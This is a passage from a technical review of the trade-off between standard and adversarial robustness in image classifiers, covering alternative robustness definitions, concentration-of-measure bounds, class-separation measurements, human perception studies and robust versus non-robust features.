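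Montasser's paper also suggests that poor robust accuracy on new data may come from the training method rather than a shortage of data. An idealised form of adversarial training picks any function in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training set. For some simple classes, that function's robust error on new data stays high however many examples there are, and only a majority vote like that of Hanneke and Shaeiri succeeds. The vote may need many training runs. Montasser constructed classes of VC dimension 10 for which any learner that relies on runs of this training needs at least 2,047 of them, whatever the size of the training set. Nobody has shown that image networks behave like these classes, but a gap between training and test accuracy does not by itself prove that there is too little data.

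### What would count against this view

If robust training lowers standard accuracy because there is too little training data, the drop should shrink towards zero as the training set grows, provided the allowed perturbation size stays the same and the network is large enough. A drop that levelled off well above zero would be strong evidence against this view. The existing evidence is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues saw the drop shrink on CIFAR-10, but Tsipras and colleagues found that robust training lowered standard accuracy once the training set was large.

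A new training method that reached high standard and robust accuracy with the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would also count against this view, at least in its simplest form. The data would then have contained enough information, and the earlier methods would have fallen short because of their inductive bias. The two explanations are already hard to separate in Raghunathan and colleagues' regression theory, where standard accuracy suffers only when data is scarce and the inductive bias is mismatched.

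The exponential version of the view is much harder to test. If removing the loss took 10³¹ images, every feasible experiment would give the same results as if the data forced a choice between robustness and accuracy. Researchers could disprove the view with datasets they can collect only if it predicted a rate of improvement, such as five percentage points per doubling of the data.

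## The view that robustness is wrongly defined

The explanations so far use the usual definition of robust risk, under which a classifier must give the original label to every input within ε of the original. Some researchers blame the trade-off on this definition. The true label can change within ε, as it does in the striped interval, and a classifier that correctly changes its answer then counts as fragile. A single ε may also be too large for some inputs and too small for others.

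### Three points on a line

Suppose inputs take only three values, all equally common. The input 0 belongs to class A, and the inputs 0.3 and 2 belong to class B. With ε = 0.2, an adversary can raise 0 to as much as 0.2 and lower 0.3 to as little as 0.1. No classifier can be robust at both points, because it would have to label every input between 0.1 and 0.2 as both A and B.

Robust accuracy is therefore at most two-thirds, but standard accuracy doesn't have to fall until ε exceeds the gap of 0.3 between the classes.

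| ε | Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A up to 0.2, B above | 100% | 67% |
| 0.35 | A up to 0.2, B above | 100% | 33% |
| 0.35 | Always B | 67% | 67% |

If each point instead has its own radius, equal to half the distance to the nearest point of the other class, the radii are 0.15, 0.15 and 1. A classifier that switches from A to B at 0.15 labels every point correctly, and moving a point by less than its radius doesn't change the label the classifier gives it.

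A fixed radius of 0.15 would also avoid the conflict, but it would require far less protection at 2 than is available there. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) uses a two-dimensional version of this example to argue that a fixed radius can lower both accuracy and robustness.

### Which label counts as correct

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares three definitions of an adversarial error, which differ in what the prediction at the perturbed input x′ has to match. The last column applies each definition to a classifier that labels all three points on the line correctly, when an adversary moves the A at 0 to 0.3.

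| Definition | The prediction at x′ must match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | The prediction at x | Error |
| Corrupted instance (the usual one) | The true label at x | Error |
| Error region | The true label at x′ | No error |

Under the error-region definition, a classifier that matches the true label everywhere has no robust error at any perturbation budget. The Bayes classifier for the striped interval therefore goes from 0% robust accuracy to 100%. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that researchers often confuse these definitions and then make claims that only seem to contradict each other.

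### Too sensitive or too invariant

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) described two opposite ways a classifier f can fail when x changes to x′ within the budget. Let O be the true label, in practice the label that people give.

- Excessive sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
- Excessive invariance: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

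A classifier can fail by reacting to harmless changes or by ignoring meaningful ones, and adversarial training targets only the first failure. No single perturbation budget prevents both if the norm is a poor measure of what people see. In one ImageNet photograph, a change with an ℓ2 length of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that withstands every change of that length has to ignore the pineapple. A classifier trained with a smaller budget may still react to harmless changes of that length.

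To measure excessive invariance, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the original to look more like it, within a set limit on the size of the change. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers agreed on a new label.

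The table gives the program's success rate and how often two networks agreed with people. The agreement figures cover only altered digits whose most common human label had changed, except in the row for unaltered digits.

| Change | Success rate | Ordinary network agrees | Network trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 99% | 99% |
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
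| ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

The alterations made by hand succeeded 26% of the time at a limit of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4. One network was certified to keep the correct label on 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on 63% of all the digits the program altered at that limit, and on only 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it guarantees the original label even when people no longer see that digit.

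The 0% in the table comes from a small sample, and it also nearly follows from the definition of robustness. A network that withstands every change of up to 0.3 must mislabel the altered image when a change within that limit turns one digit into another. The new finding is that such digits exist at a budget commonly used for MNIST. A smaller budget does not fully solve the problem, because networks trained with budgets below 0.1 also agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

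These results don't explain why robust training lowers standard accuracy, since every network in the experiment scored 99% on unaltered digits. MNIST digits are centred and cleaned up, so few in the test set lie between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a network can therefore rely on patterns that are robust but have little to do with the digit's identity. For example, the number of bright pixels helps predict an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4.

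In a follow-up on MNIST, *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, 2023) tested whether training on both kinds of altered digit would help.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Agreement with people on label-changing digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
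| Both kinds of altered digit at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds gave a better balance, but the resulting network did worse on each kind than the best specialised network. The last two columns each come from only 100 images.

For photographs, most of the evidence that perturbations change the correct label comes from larger budgets than the benchmarks use. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, reliably misled people on CIFAR-10. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue from measured distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the classes are separated at 8/255. However, Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked images at that budget that no longer fit their labels.

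### Counting only changes that keep the label

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, proposed ignoring any perturbation that changes the true label. They take the true label from a reference classifier g, such as a person. With a loss of 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match, their adversarial risk is

E[ max over δ of { loss(f(x + δ), g(x)) − loss(f(x), g(x)) } ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) = g(x)

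The subtraction leaves out inputs on which f already disagrees with g, since those are ordinary errors. Training would minimise the standard risk plus λ times this adversarial risk, where λ sets the weight on robustness.

Suggala and colleagues proved that if g is the Bayes classifier and f can be any function, this removes the trade-off for every λ:

1. The adversary can always choose no change, so the adversarial risk is never below zero.
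2. If f = g, the adversarial risk is exactly zero, because the only perturbations that count leave g's label unchanged.
3. The Bayes classifier also has the lowest standard risk, so it minimises both terms at once.

They also proved a converse for the usual definition. If every Bayes classifier has a boundary that some inputs can cross within ε, then a large enough λ makes the best solution less accurate than the Bayes classifier.

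The theorem depends heavily on the choice of g. In the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the Bayes classifier relies on thousands of weak features. If g is that classifier, an attack on the weak features changes the "true" label and no longer counts as an attack, so robustness doesn't conflict with accuracy. If g is a person who looks only at the strong feature, the attack leaves the label unchanged and the two conflict again. Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that a trade-off remains when g is not the Bayes classifier.

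The new risk also doesn't penalise a model for keeping its prediction when the true label changes, so it doesn't address excessive invariance. Suggala and colleagues leave training algorithms for this risk to future work and report no gain in accuracy on real data.

### Following the true probabilities

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the problem can arise even if the most likely label never changes within the budget. Let p(y|x) be the true probability of each label at x and q(y|x) the model's estimate. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. The usual robust error and their replacement, called SCORE, are:

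usual robust error = E[ max over x′ near x of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

SCORE = E[ max over x′ near x of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) ) ]

Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.6 at x and 0.8 at a nearby x′. A model that reports both correctly has a loss of about 0.105 at x′ under the usual definition, which treats 0.6 as the right answer there too. Under SCORE, its loss is zero. A model that reports the true probabilities everywhere therefore minimises both SCORE and the standard error, which provably removes the trade-off.

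Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so SCORE cannot be computed directly. Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with a true distance and proved that

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C

Here R is the usual robust error measured with that distance, and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. Lowering R helps until it falls below C. Lowering it further then raises the lower bound on SCORE, because the model has become smoother than the true probabilities.

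Training with plain distances worked poorly, so Pang and colleagues used squared error in their main experiments. In a controlled test with a small network on CIFAR-10, replacing the KL divergence in TRADES with squared error raised standard accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%. They then trained larger networks with a million generated images and compared them with published results for networks trained with the same number.

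| Dataset and network | Standard accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97% → 88.61% | 60.73% → 61.04% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 86.94% → 89.01% | 63.58% → 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.18% → 63.66% | 30.81% → 31.08% |

These gains come partly from squared error and partly from the weight placed on robustness. The new models in the table used a weight of 3. With a weight of 6, the smaller CIFAR-10 network reached a standard accuracy of only 86.64%. With the weight of 3, its loss of standard accuracy was 6.2 points, down from 8.8, relative to the 94.78% that RobustBench lists for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. The new models thus reduced the trade-off but did not remove it, and Pang and colleagues attribute the rest to limited data.

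### A radius that adapts to the data

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, let the radius vary from input to input. Let B(x) be the largest ball around x on which the Bayes classifier gives one label, and B_h(x) the same for a classifier h. Where there are no data, the Bayes classifier takes the label of the nearer class. Then

adaptive robust loss = 1 if h(x) ≠ y or B(x) is not contained in B_h(x), and 0 otherwise

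The Bayes classifier always meets the condition on the balls, so its adaptive robust error equals its standard error and the trade-off disappears by definition. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved a similar result for regions that need not be balls, and showed that no classifier with the highest possible accuracy can have larger regions around every input. Nearest-neighbour voting approaches this ideal as the data grow, provided the number of neighbours grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

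Chowdhury and Urner also bounded the loss in accuracy that a fixed radius ε can cause. If a share s of inputs lies within ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary, the most robust classifier's standard accuracy is at most s below the Bayes classifier's. This follows because the Bayes classifier's robust error is at most its standard error plus s. The most robust classifier's robust error is no higher than the Bayes classifier's, and its standard error cannot exceed its own robust error. For the data alone to force a loss of 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10, at least 12% of the pictures would have to lie within ε of the boundary.

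In practice, Chowdhury and Urner set each radius to a fraction of the distance to the nearest training example of another class. Fractions of up to one-half never produce contradictory labels. Chowdhury and Urner proved that nearest-neighbour classification still reaches perfect standard accuracy with enough data when labels have no noise. A later version of the paper is titled *Robustness Should Not Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2022).

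Their experiments used tiny networks, a fraction of two-thirds, and extra training points drawn at random from each ball. On six small real datasets, standard error fell on five and stayed at zero on the sixth. Adaptive robust error fell on four, for example from 8.0% to 1.7% on banknotes, but rose slightly on the heart disease and Parkinson's data. The tests also drew points at random instead of searching for the worst one, so they are weak evidence of resistance to an adversary.

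*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) applies a related idea to image networks. It finds that examples the model misclassifies or classifies with low confidence contribute most to the trade-off, so it gives each training example its own perturbation budget.

### The problem of testing against the true label

The main practical objection to these definitions is that an evaluator would need to know the true label at every perturbed input. Liu prefers the usual definition for this reason. AutoAttack can test thousands of images using only the labels already in the dataset, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed 40 people to label a few hundred digits.

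A better measure of distance would not avoid the problem. If it placed any two inputs of the same class closer together than any two inputs of different classes, an evaluator could classify every input correctly by finding its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that constructing such a distance is as hard as the classification task itself.

Substitutes for the true label can be unreliable. When Rauter and colleagues retrained an ordinary network on digits labelled by the program that had altered them, its standard accuracy fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. With human labels it fell only to 95.0%. Suggala and colleagues suggest using a well-trained network as the reference, but perturbations often transfer between networks. If an attack fooled both the model and the reference, the evaluator would mistake it for a real change of label and not count it.

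The usual definition also relies on a judgement about true labels, because someone has to choose a budget small enough to preserve them. If that judgement is right for every input, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions give the same score. Pang and colleagues assume this in their tests, so they could keep AutoAttack and the usual measure of robust accuracy.

### Attackers who ignore the definition

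An attacker has no reason to stay within a radius chosen to suit the data. In the line example, the classifier that switches at 0.15 has a perfect adaptive score, but an attacker who can move inputs by 0.2 can still change its answer at 0 and at 0.3. Adaptive radii give the least protection to inputs near another class, which are the easiest to attack.

Whether such an attack causes a real error depends on what the label describes. If it describes the picture itself, a 3 redrawn as a 5 is now a 5, and a classifier should label it as one. If the label describes something the input is only evidence of, changing the input does not change the correct label. A malicious PDF is still malicious after an attacker adds keywords to make its keyword counts resemble those of a legitimate file, and a car is still 10 metres away after someone tampers with the camera. In these cases the perturbation budget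 should reflect what the attacker can do, and any accuracy lost by making the classifier robust within that budget is a real trade-off.

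## Whether accurate and robust classifiers exist for real images

Explanations of the trade-off differ first on whether any classifier could have both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy on photographs. If the data make the two incompatible, no such classifier exists. If the trade-off arises because the models are too simple or there is too little training data, one may exist, but nobody has managed to represent or find it. The overlapping classes of Tsipras and colleagues provide one argument that none exists. Another is based on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and applies even when classes do not overlap.

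### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied classifying inputs by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. Comparing an input's length with 1.15 always gives the right answer, and no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.15 can alter it.

"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, using 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points, but a gradient search confined to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

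Gilmer and colleagues then proved a limit for every possible classifier. If it gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For n = 500:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Greatest possible average distance to an error |
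|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
| 1 in ten million | 0.23 |

The errors are as far away as possible when they form a cap around one pole. In 500 dimensions, almost every point is close to the equator for any choice of pole, because a single coordinate is typically only about 1/√500, or 0.045. A cap covering 1% of the sphere therefore begins only about 0.10 from the equator.

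Further down the table, the error rate falls and the distance to the nearest error grows. The theorem predicts that accurate classifiers will be fragile, but not that robustness lowers accuracy. On the spheres, sixty networks of three designs came close to the theorem's limit at every error rate that Gilmer and colleagues could measure, so the only way to move errors much further away is to make fewer of them.

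One network design, which squares the values in its hidden layer, learned a perfect classifier for the task when given unlimited data. But when the researchers started it at a perfect solution and continued ordinary training, it moved away from that solution, and errors reappeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

### Concentration of measure

The sphere is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional distributions, any region with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to all such distributions. Their result is

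robust error ≥ h(standard error, ε)

where h(α, ε) is the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a region containing a share α. Robust error here follows the error-region definition from the previous section, which uses the true label of the perturbed input.

For independent standard normal coordinates and an ℓ2 budget, h(α, ε) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With 3,072 coordinates, a typical input has a length of about 55. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, a change of length 4.65 is enough to reach an error from 99% of inputs. If it is wrong on only 0.01%, the same change reaches an error from at least 82%, and reaching one from 99% can require a length of up to 6.05. Here too, lower standard error permits more robustness, and if a classifier makes no errors, there are none for an adversary to reach.

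Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a different kind of limit, which depends on how widely a class is spread and not on the error rate. Treat each image as a point in a cube, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and suppose the classifier gives a certain label to at most half of the cube. A random image of that class is then misclassified, or can be given another label by an ℓ2 change of length ε, with probability at least

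1 − U·e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

U is the highest density of the class, on a scale where images spread evenly over the whole cube have a density of 1. If U = 1, a change of length 1 succeeds on at least 99.97% of images.

Real classes are far less spread out than that. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, even a class that fills the darker half of every pixel's range has U = 2³⁰⁷². For ℓ2 perturbations, the bound is then uninformative until ε exceeds about 18, while the usual budget is 0.5. At the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the bound is negative even for U = 1.

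Shafahi and colleagues also showed that having more dimensions does not by itself make robust classification harder. Replacing each pixel of a handwritten digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions but only doubles every ℓ2 distance, so the limits on robustness stay the same relative to the size of the images. They suggest that the variety of images within a class matters more, and that this is why CIFAR-10 is harder than digits enlarged to about as many pixels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), on the theory of deep learning, concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

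### How concentrated real images are

The function h can also be estimated from data. Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of MNIST digits but lies at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, much closer than the geometry requires.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched CIFAR-10 for a region that contains at least 5% of the images and has as few others as possible within a distance of 8/255. Their best region contained 5.9% of test images, and 18.1% were either in it or within that distance of it. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found a much better region by using regions that lie on one side of a flat boundary. It contained 5.2% of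 images, and only 6.3% were either in it or within the same distance of it.

Concentration therefore allows a classifier with about 95% standard accuracy and 94% robust accuracy, whereas the best CIFAR-10 models reach about 75% robust accuracy. Sampling error aside, a search like this can only overstate how concentrated the images are, since it might miss a region that would give a lower estimate. This makes the finding that concentration is not the main obstacle fairly secure.

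However, such a region may not resemble the set of inputs that any real classifier gets wrong. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that h does not depend on labels. When two classes each follow a bell curve, for example, the region that is hardest to reach lies far out on one side, where classification is easiest. Real classifiers tend to make errors on ambiguous images.

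They measured ambiguity with labels that many people had given to each CIFAR-10 test image. An image's score is 1 minus the share of people who chose its official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. If 70% say "cat", the official label, and 20% say "dog", the score is 0.5. The average score across all test images is below 0.1, but the images that leading robust models misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23.

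Zhang and Evans's estimate of the highest possible robust accuracy for classifiers with a standard error of at least 8% fell from about 90% to 82% when they required the error region to score at least 0.17. A better search could raise this estimate, as Prescott and colleagues raised the earlier one. The estimate also doesn't cover the best robust models, which now have standard errors below 8%.

### Distances between classes

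Yang and colleagues addressed the question more directly by measuring, in four datasets, the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. If two images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, no input is within ε of both, so a classifier can be robust at both. The datasets included SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of the ImageNet classes.

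| Dataset | ε | Separation needed (2ε) | Closest pair of training images | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The training-set figure for SVHN leaves out three of 73,257 images, namely a duplicate pair with conflicting labels and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet had three duplicate pairs and two very noisy images. The ε of 0.005 for Restricted ImageNet is small, but the separation would also be more than enough for the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, or about 0.016.

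They then proved that if a distribution's classes are separated in this way, some classifier has perfect standard and robust accuracy. This classifier gives each input the class of the nearest possible image. If the smallest distance between possible images of different classes is 2r, it classifies every image correctly even after a perturbation smaller than r.

1. Take an image x of class A, and let the adversary move it by less than r, to x′.
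2. Since x is a member of A, the distance from x′ to class A is less than r.
3. Every member of another class is at least 2r from x, and so more than r from x′.
4. Class A is still the nearest, and the classifier's answer does not change.

In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images of different classes differ by 54 brightness steps in at least one pixel value. An attack that changes each pixel value of a training image by at most 8 steps therefore leaves it at least 46 steps from every training image of another class. The distances to the classes also change gradually as the image changes, so a classifier that compares them is based on a smooth function. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

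### Why a separated sample is not enough

The theorem concerns every image the distribution could produce, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appeared in the test sets. They also argue that the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic because its classes are not separated.

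A sample from that distribution would pass the same test, even though the distribution forces a severe trade-off. With the earlier settings of 10,000 weak features and a budget of 0.06, the closest two examples with different labels in a sample of 50,000 would typically be about 4.4 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, far more than the 0.12 needed.

Two inputs are far apart in ℓ∞ distance if they differ a lot in even one coordinate, and with thousands of coordinates they nearly always do. Random examples are therefore far from one another, even within the same class. The question for a CIFAR-10 picture is whether any possible picture of another class lies within 16 brightness steps of it. Prach and Lampert's estimate of 10³¹ images suggests that 50,000 are far too few to rule this out.

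The measurements show that a classifier can label every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set correctly under every change of up to 8/255, for example by storing the whole set. The test images therefore don't rule out a perfect leaderboard score. It is unknown whether any classifier can do equally well on new pictures.

### Pairs that no classifier can get right

Optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another, gives an exact minimum for robust error. In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) start by observing that if an adversary can turn two examples of different classes into the same input, every classifier must fail on at least one of them.

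Suppose a dataset has ten cats and ten dogs, and three cats can each be paired with a different dog in this way. Any classifier then gets at least three of the 20 wrong under attack, a robust error of at least 15%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that, for two equally common classes, the largest possible set of such pairs gives the lowest robust error a classifier can achieve.

They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. With an ℓ∞ adversary, the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest, and Yang and colleagues describe them as zero at the usual budgets. These bounds agree with the distances in the table but aren't independent evidence, because no two CIFAR-10 training images of different classes can conflict until ε reaches 0.106, or 27 brightness steps. The minimum error on those images therefore has to be zero at 8 steps. The bounds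 also have the same weakness as the distances, because a sample with no conflicting pairs can come from a distribution that has many.

The minimum rises above zero at larger ℓ2 budgets, but trained networks still did worse than this minimum. On the CIFAR-10 pair, adversarial training failed completely at budgets above 1.5, three times the value RobustBench uses.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the method to many classes, where it is not enough to check which pairs of images can be made identical. For example, if any two of three equally common images from different classes can be made identical, but not all three at once, a classifier that guesses between the two possible classes is right half the time. If all three can be made identical, the best possible robust accuracy is one third. Dai and colleagues found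 that adversarially trained models fall much further short of the optimum with many classes than with two.

### What training finds instead

Yang and colleagues also looked at why training might fail to find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% standard accuracy on its training images and about 93% accuracy on them under a ten-step PGD attack. On test images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The trade-off therefore appeared almost entirely on images the network had not been trained on.

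Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to discourage memorising, reduced this gap. On SVHN, it raised the standard accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network with dropout had a standard accuracy of 96.7%, so the loss in standard accuracy from using TRADES was 2.6 points with dropout, compared with 4.0 without it. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised standard accuracy by less than one point for the same setting of TRADES. These results are consistent with the existence of a better classifier, but also with a distribution in which part of the loss is unavoidable and part comes from poor training.

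### People as an existence proof

People recognise objects in photographs, and changes of a few brightness steps do not seem to affect this. If so, the human visual system is an accurate and robust classifier, and the data do not require a choice between accuracy and robustness. The argument has some force for CIFAR-10, because people supplied the labels and mostly agree with them. More than 80% of the test images have an ambiguity score below 0.1 on the scale of Zhang and Evans.

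The weak step in the argument is the claim that human vision is robust. An attacker can compute the gradients of a network's loss but not those of a person's visual system, so experimenters have to design perturbations against networks and hope that they also fool people. As with the early defences, accuracy under such attacks is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Some attacks do transfer to people. Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, flashed pictures for about 60 to 70 milliseconds and asked people to choose between two classes. Perturbations of up to 32 brightness steps, designed to fool several networks at once, made people choose the wrong class more often. The same perturbations had less effect when turned upside down, so reduced picture quality was not the only cause. But 32 steps is four times the CIFAR-10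 budget and eight times the ImageNet one, and people had little time to look.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran et al., 2023) removed the time pressure and used much smaller changes. People saw two altered pictures, neither of which looked like a cat, and were asked which was more cat-like. They picked the one altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had moved by more than 2 steps. Human vision is therefore sensitive to changes well within the usual budgets. This is not a failure of robust accuracy, though, because the preference was slight and people would still have named both objects correctly.

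Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used stronger attacks in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Perturbations computed on ordinary networks hardly affected the categories that people reported, but perturbations of the same size computed on adversarially trained networks often changed them. The perturbations had ℓ2 lengths of up to 30, and a length of 30 is about 20 brightness steps per value in a 224 × 224 pixel image. People looked robust until the experimenters computed the attacks on a better model of human vision, and a still better model might change people's answers with smaller perturbations.

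When a perturbation changes what most people see, it is also unclear whether they are mistaken or the picture's correct label has changed. Bartoldson and colleagues' tests with people, described in a later section, raise this problem even at the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Human vision is still good evidence that a classifier can be far more robust than ordinary networks while losing little accuracy, but it does not show that robust accuracy at 8/255 could match the 99.5% standard accuracy of the best ordinary model.

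### Evidence that would decide the question

A single classifier with about 99% standard and robust accuracy on newly collected images would show that accurate and robust classifiers exist for CIFAR-10, provided its robustness was certified or held up against attacks tailored to it. Showing that none exist is harder, because the argument has to cover classifiers that nobody has built.

Chowdhury and Urner's bound implies that the data can account for the whole 3.7-point gap between Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and the best ordinary one only if at least 3.7% of pictures lie within ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary. To look for such pictures, researchers could attack a random sample with the strongest robust networks available, ask many people to label the results, and count how often the majority label changes. A very low count would make it less plausible that the data forces a large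 loss of accuracy, although the search could miss some changes. A high count would leave such a loss possible without proving it.

Generated images are another test because their distribution is known exactly. Prescott and colleagues cite work that calculated limits on robustness for images from generative models trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They caution that these distributions may differ from those of real photographs, and a generator could easily leave out the rare, ambiguous images on which the answer depends.

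## Whether standard accuracy depends on patterns that small perturbations erase

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that the accuracy of ordinary networks may depend on patterns that an attack can erase. This could be true even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs. A network that stops using those patterns becomes less accurate unless it can get the same information from features of the image that are harder to erase.

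### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave these patterns a formal definition. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry a picture looks, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of +1 and −1:

usefulness = E[ y·f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ) ]

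A feature is useful if its usefulness is above zero, and robust if its robust usefulness is also above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but a robust usefulness below zero, so an adversary can reverse its link to the label.

The distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, contains both kinds of feature. The strong feature has a usefulness of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and an adversary with a perturbation budget of 0.06 can lower this only to 0.84. The average of the weak features, once rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.95, and the same adversary can lower it to −0.95. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so it does not favor the strong feature.

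### Ordinary training on robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to select them:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training picture, take a second one at random. Change the second picture's pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responds to it almost as it does to the first.
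3. Give the changed picture the first picture's label.
4. Train a new network on the changed pictures in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered test pictures.

The second picture is random, so its own content is unrelated to the label. Only features that the robust network uses should still predict the label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

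| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures made with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, pictures made with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training pictures made an ordinarily trained network much more robust, so ordinary training does not always produce fragile networks. But the gain was partial, and it was measured with the PGD attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy of 18.9% at ε = 0.5, which they consider too low to show that robust features are enough for a robust model.

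### Learning from labels that look wrong

The other experiment tested whether non-robust features are useful on their own:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
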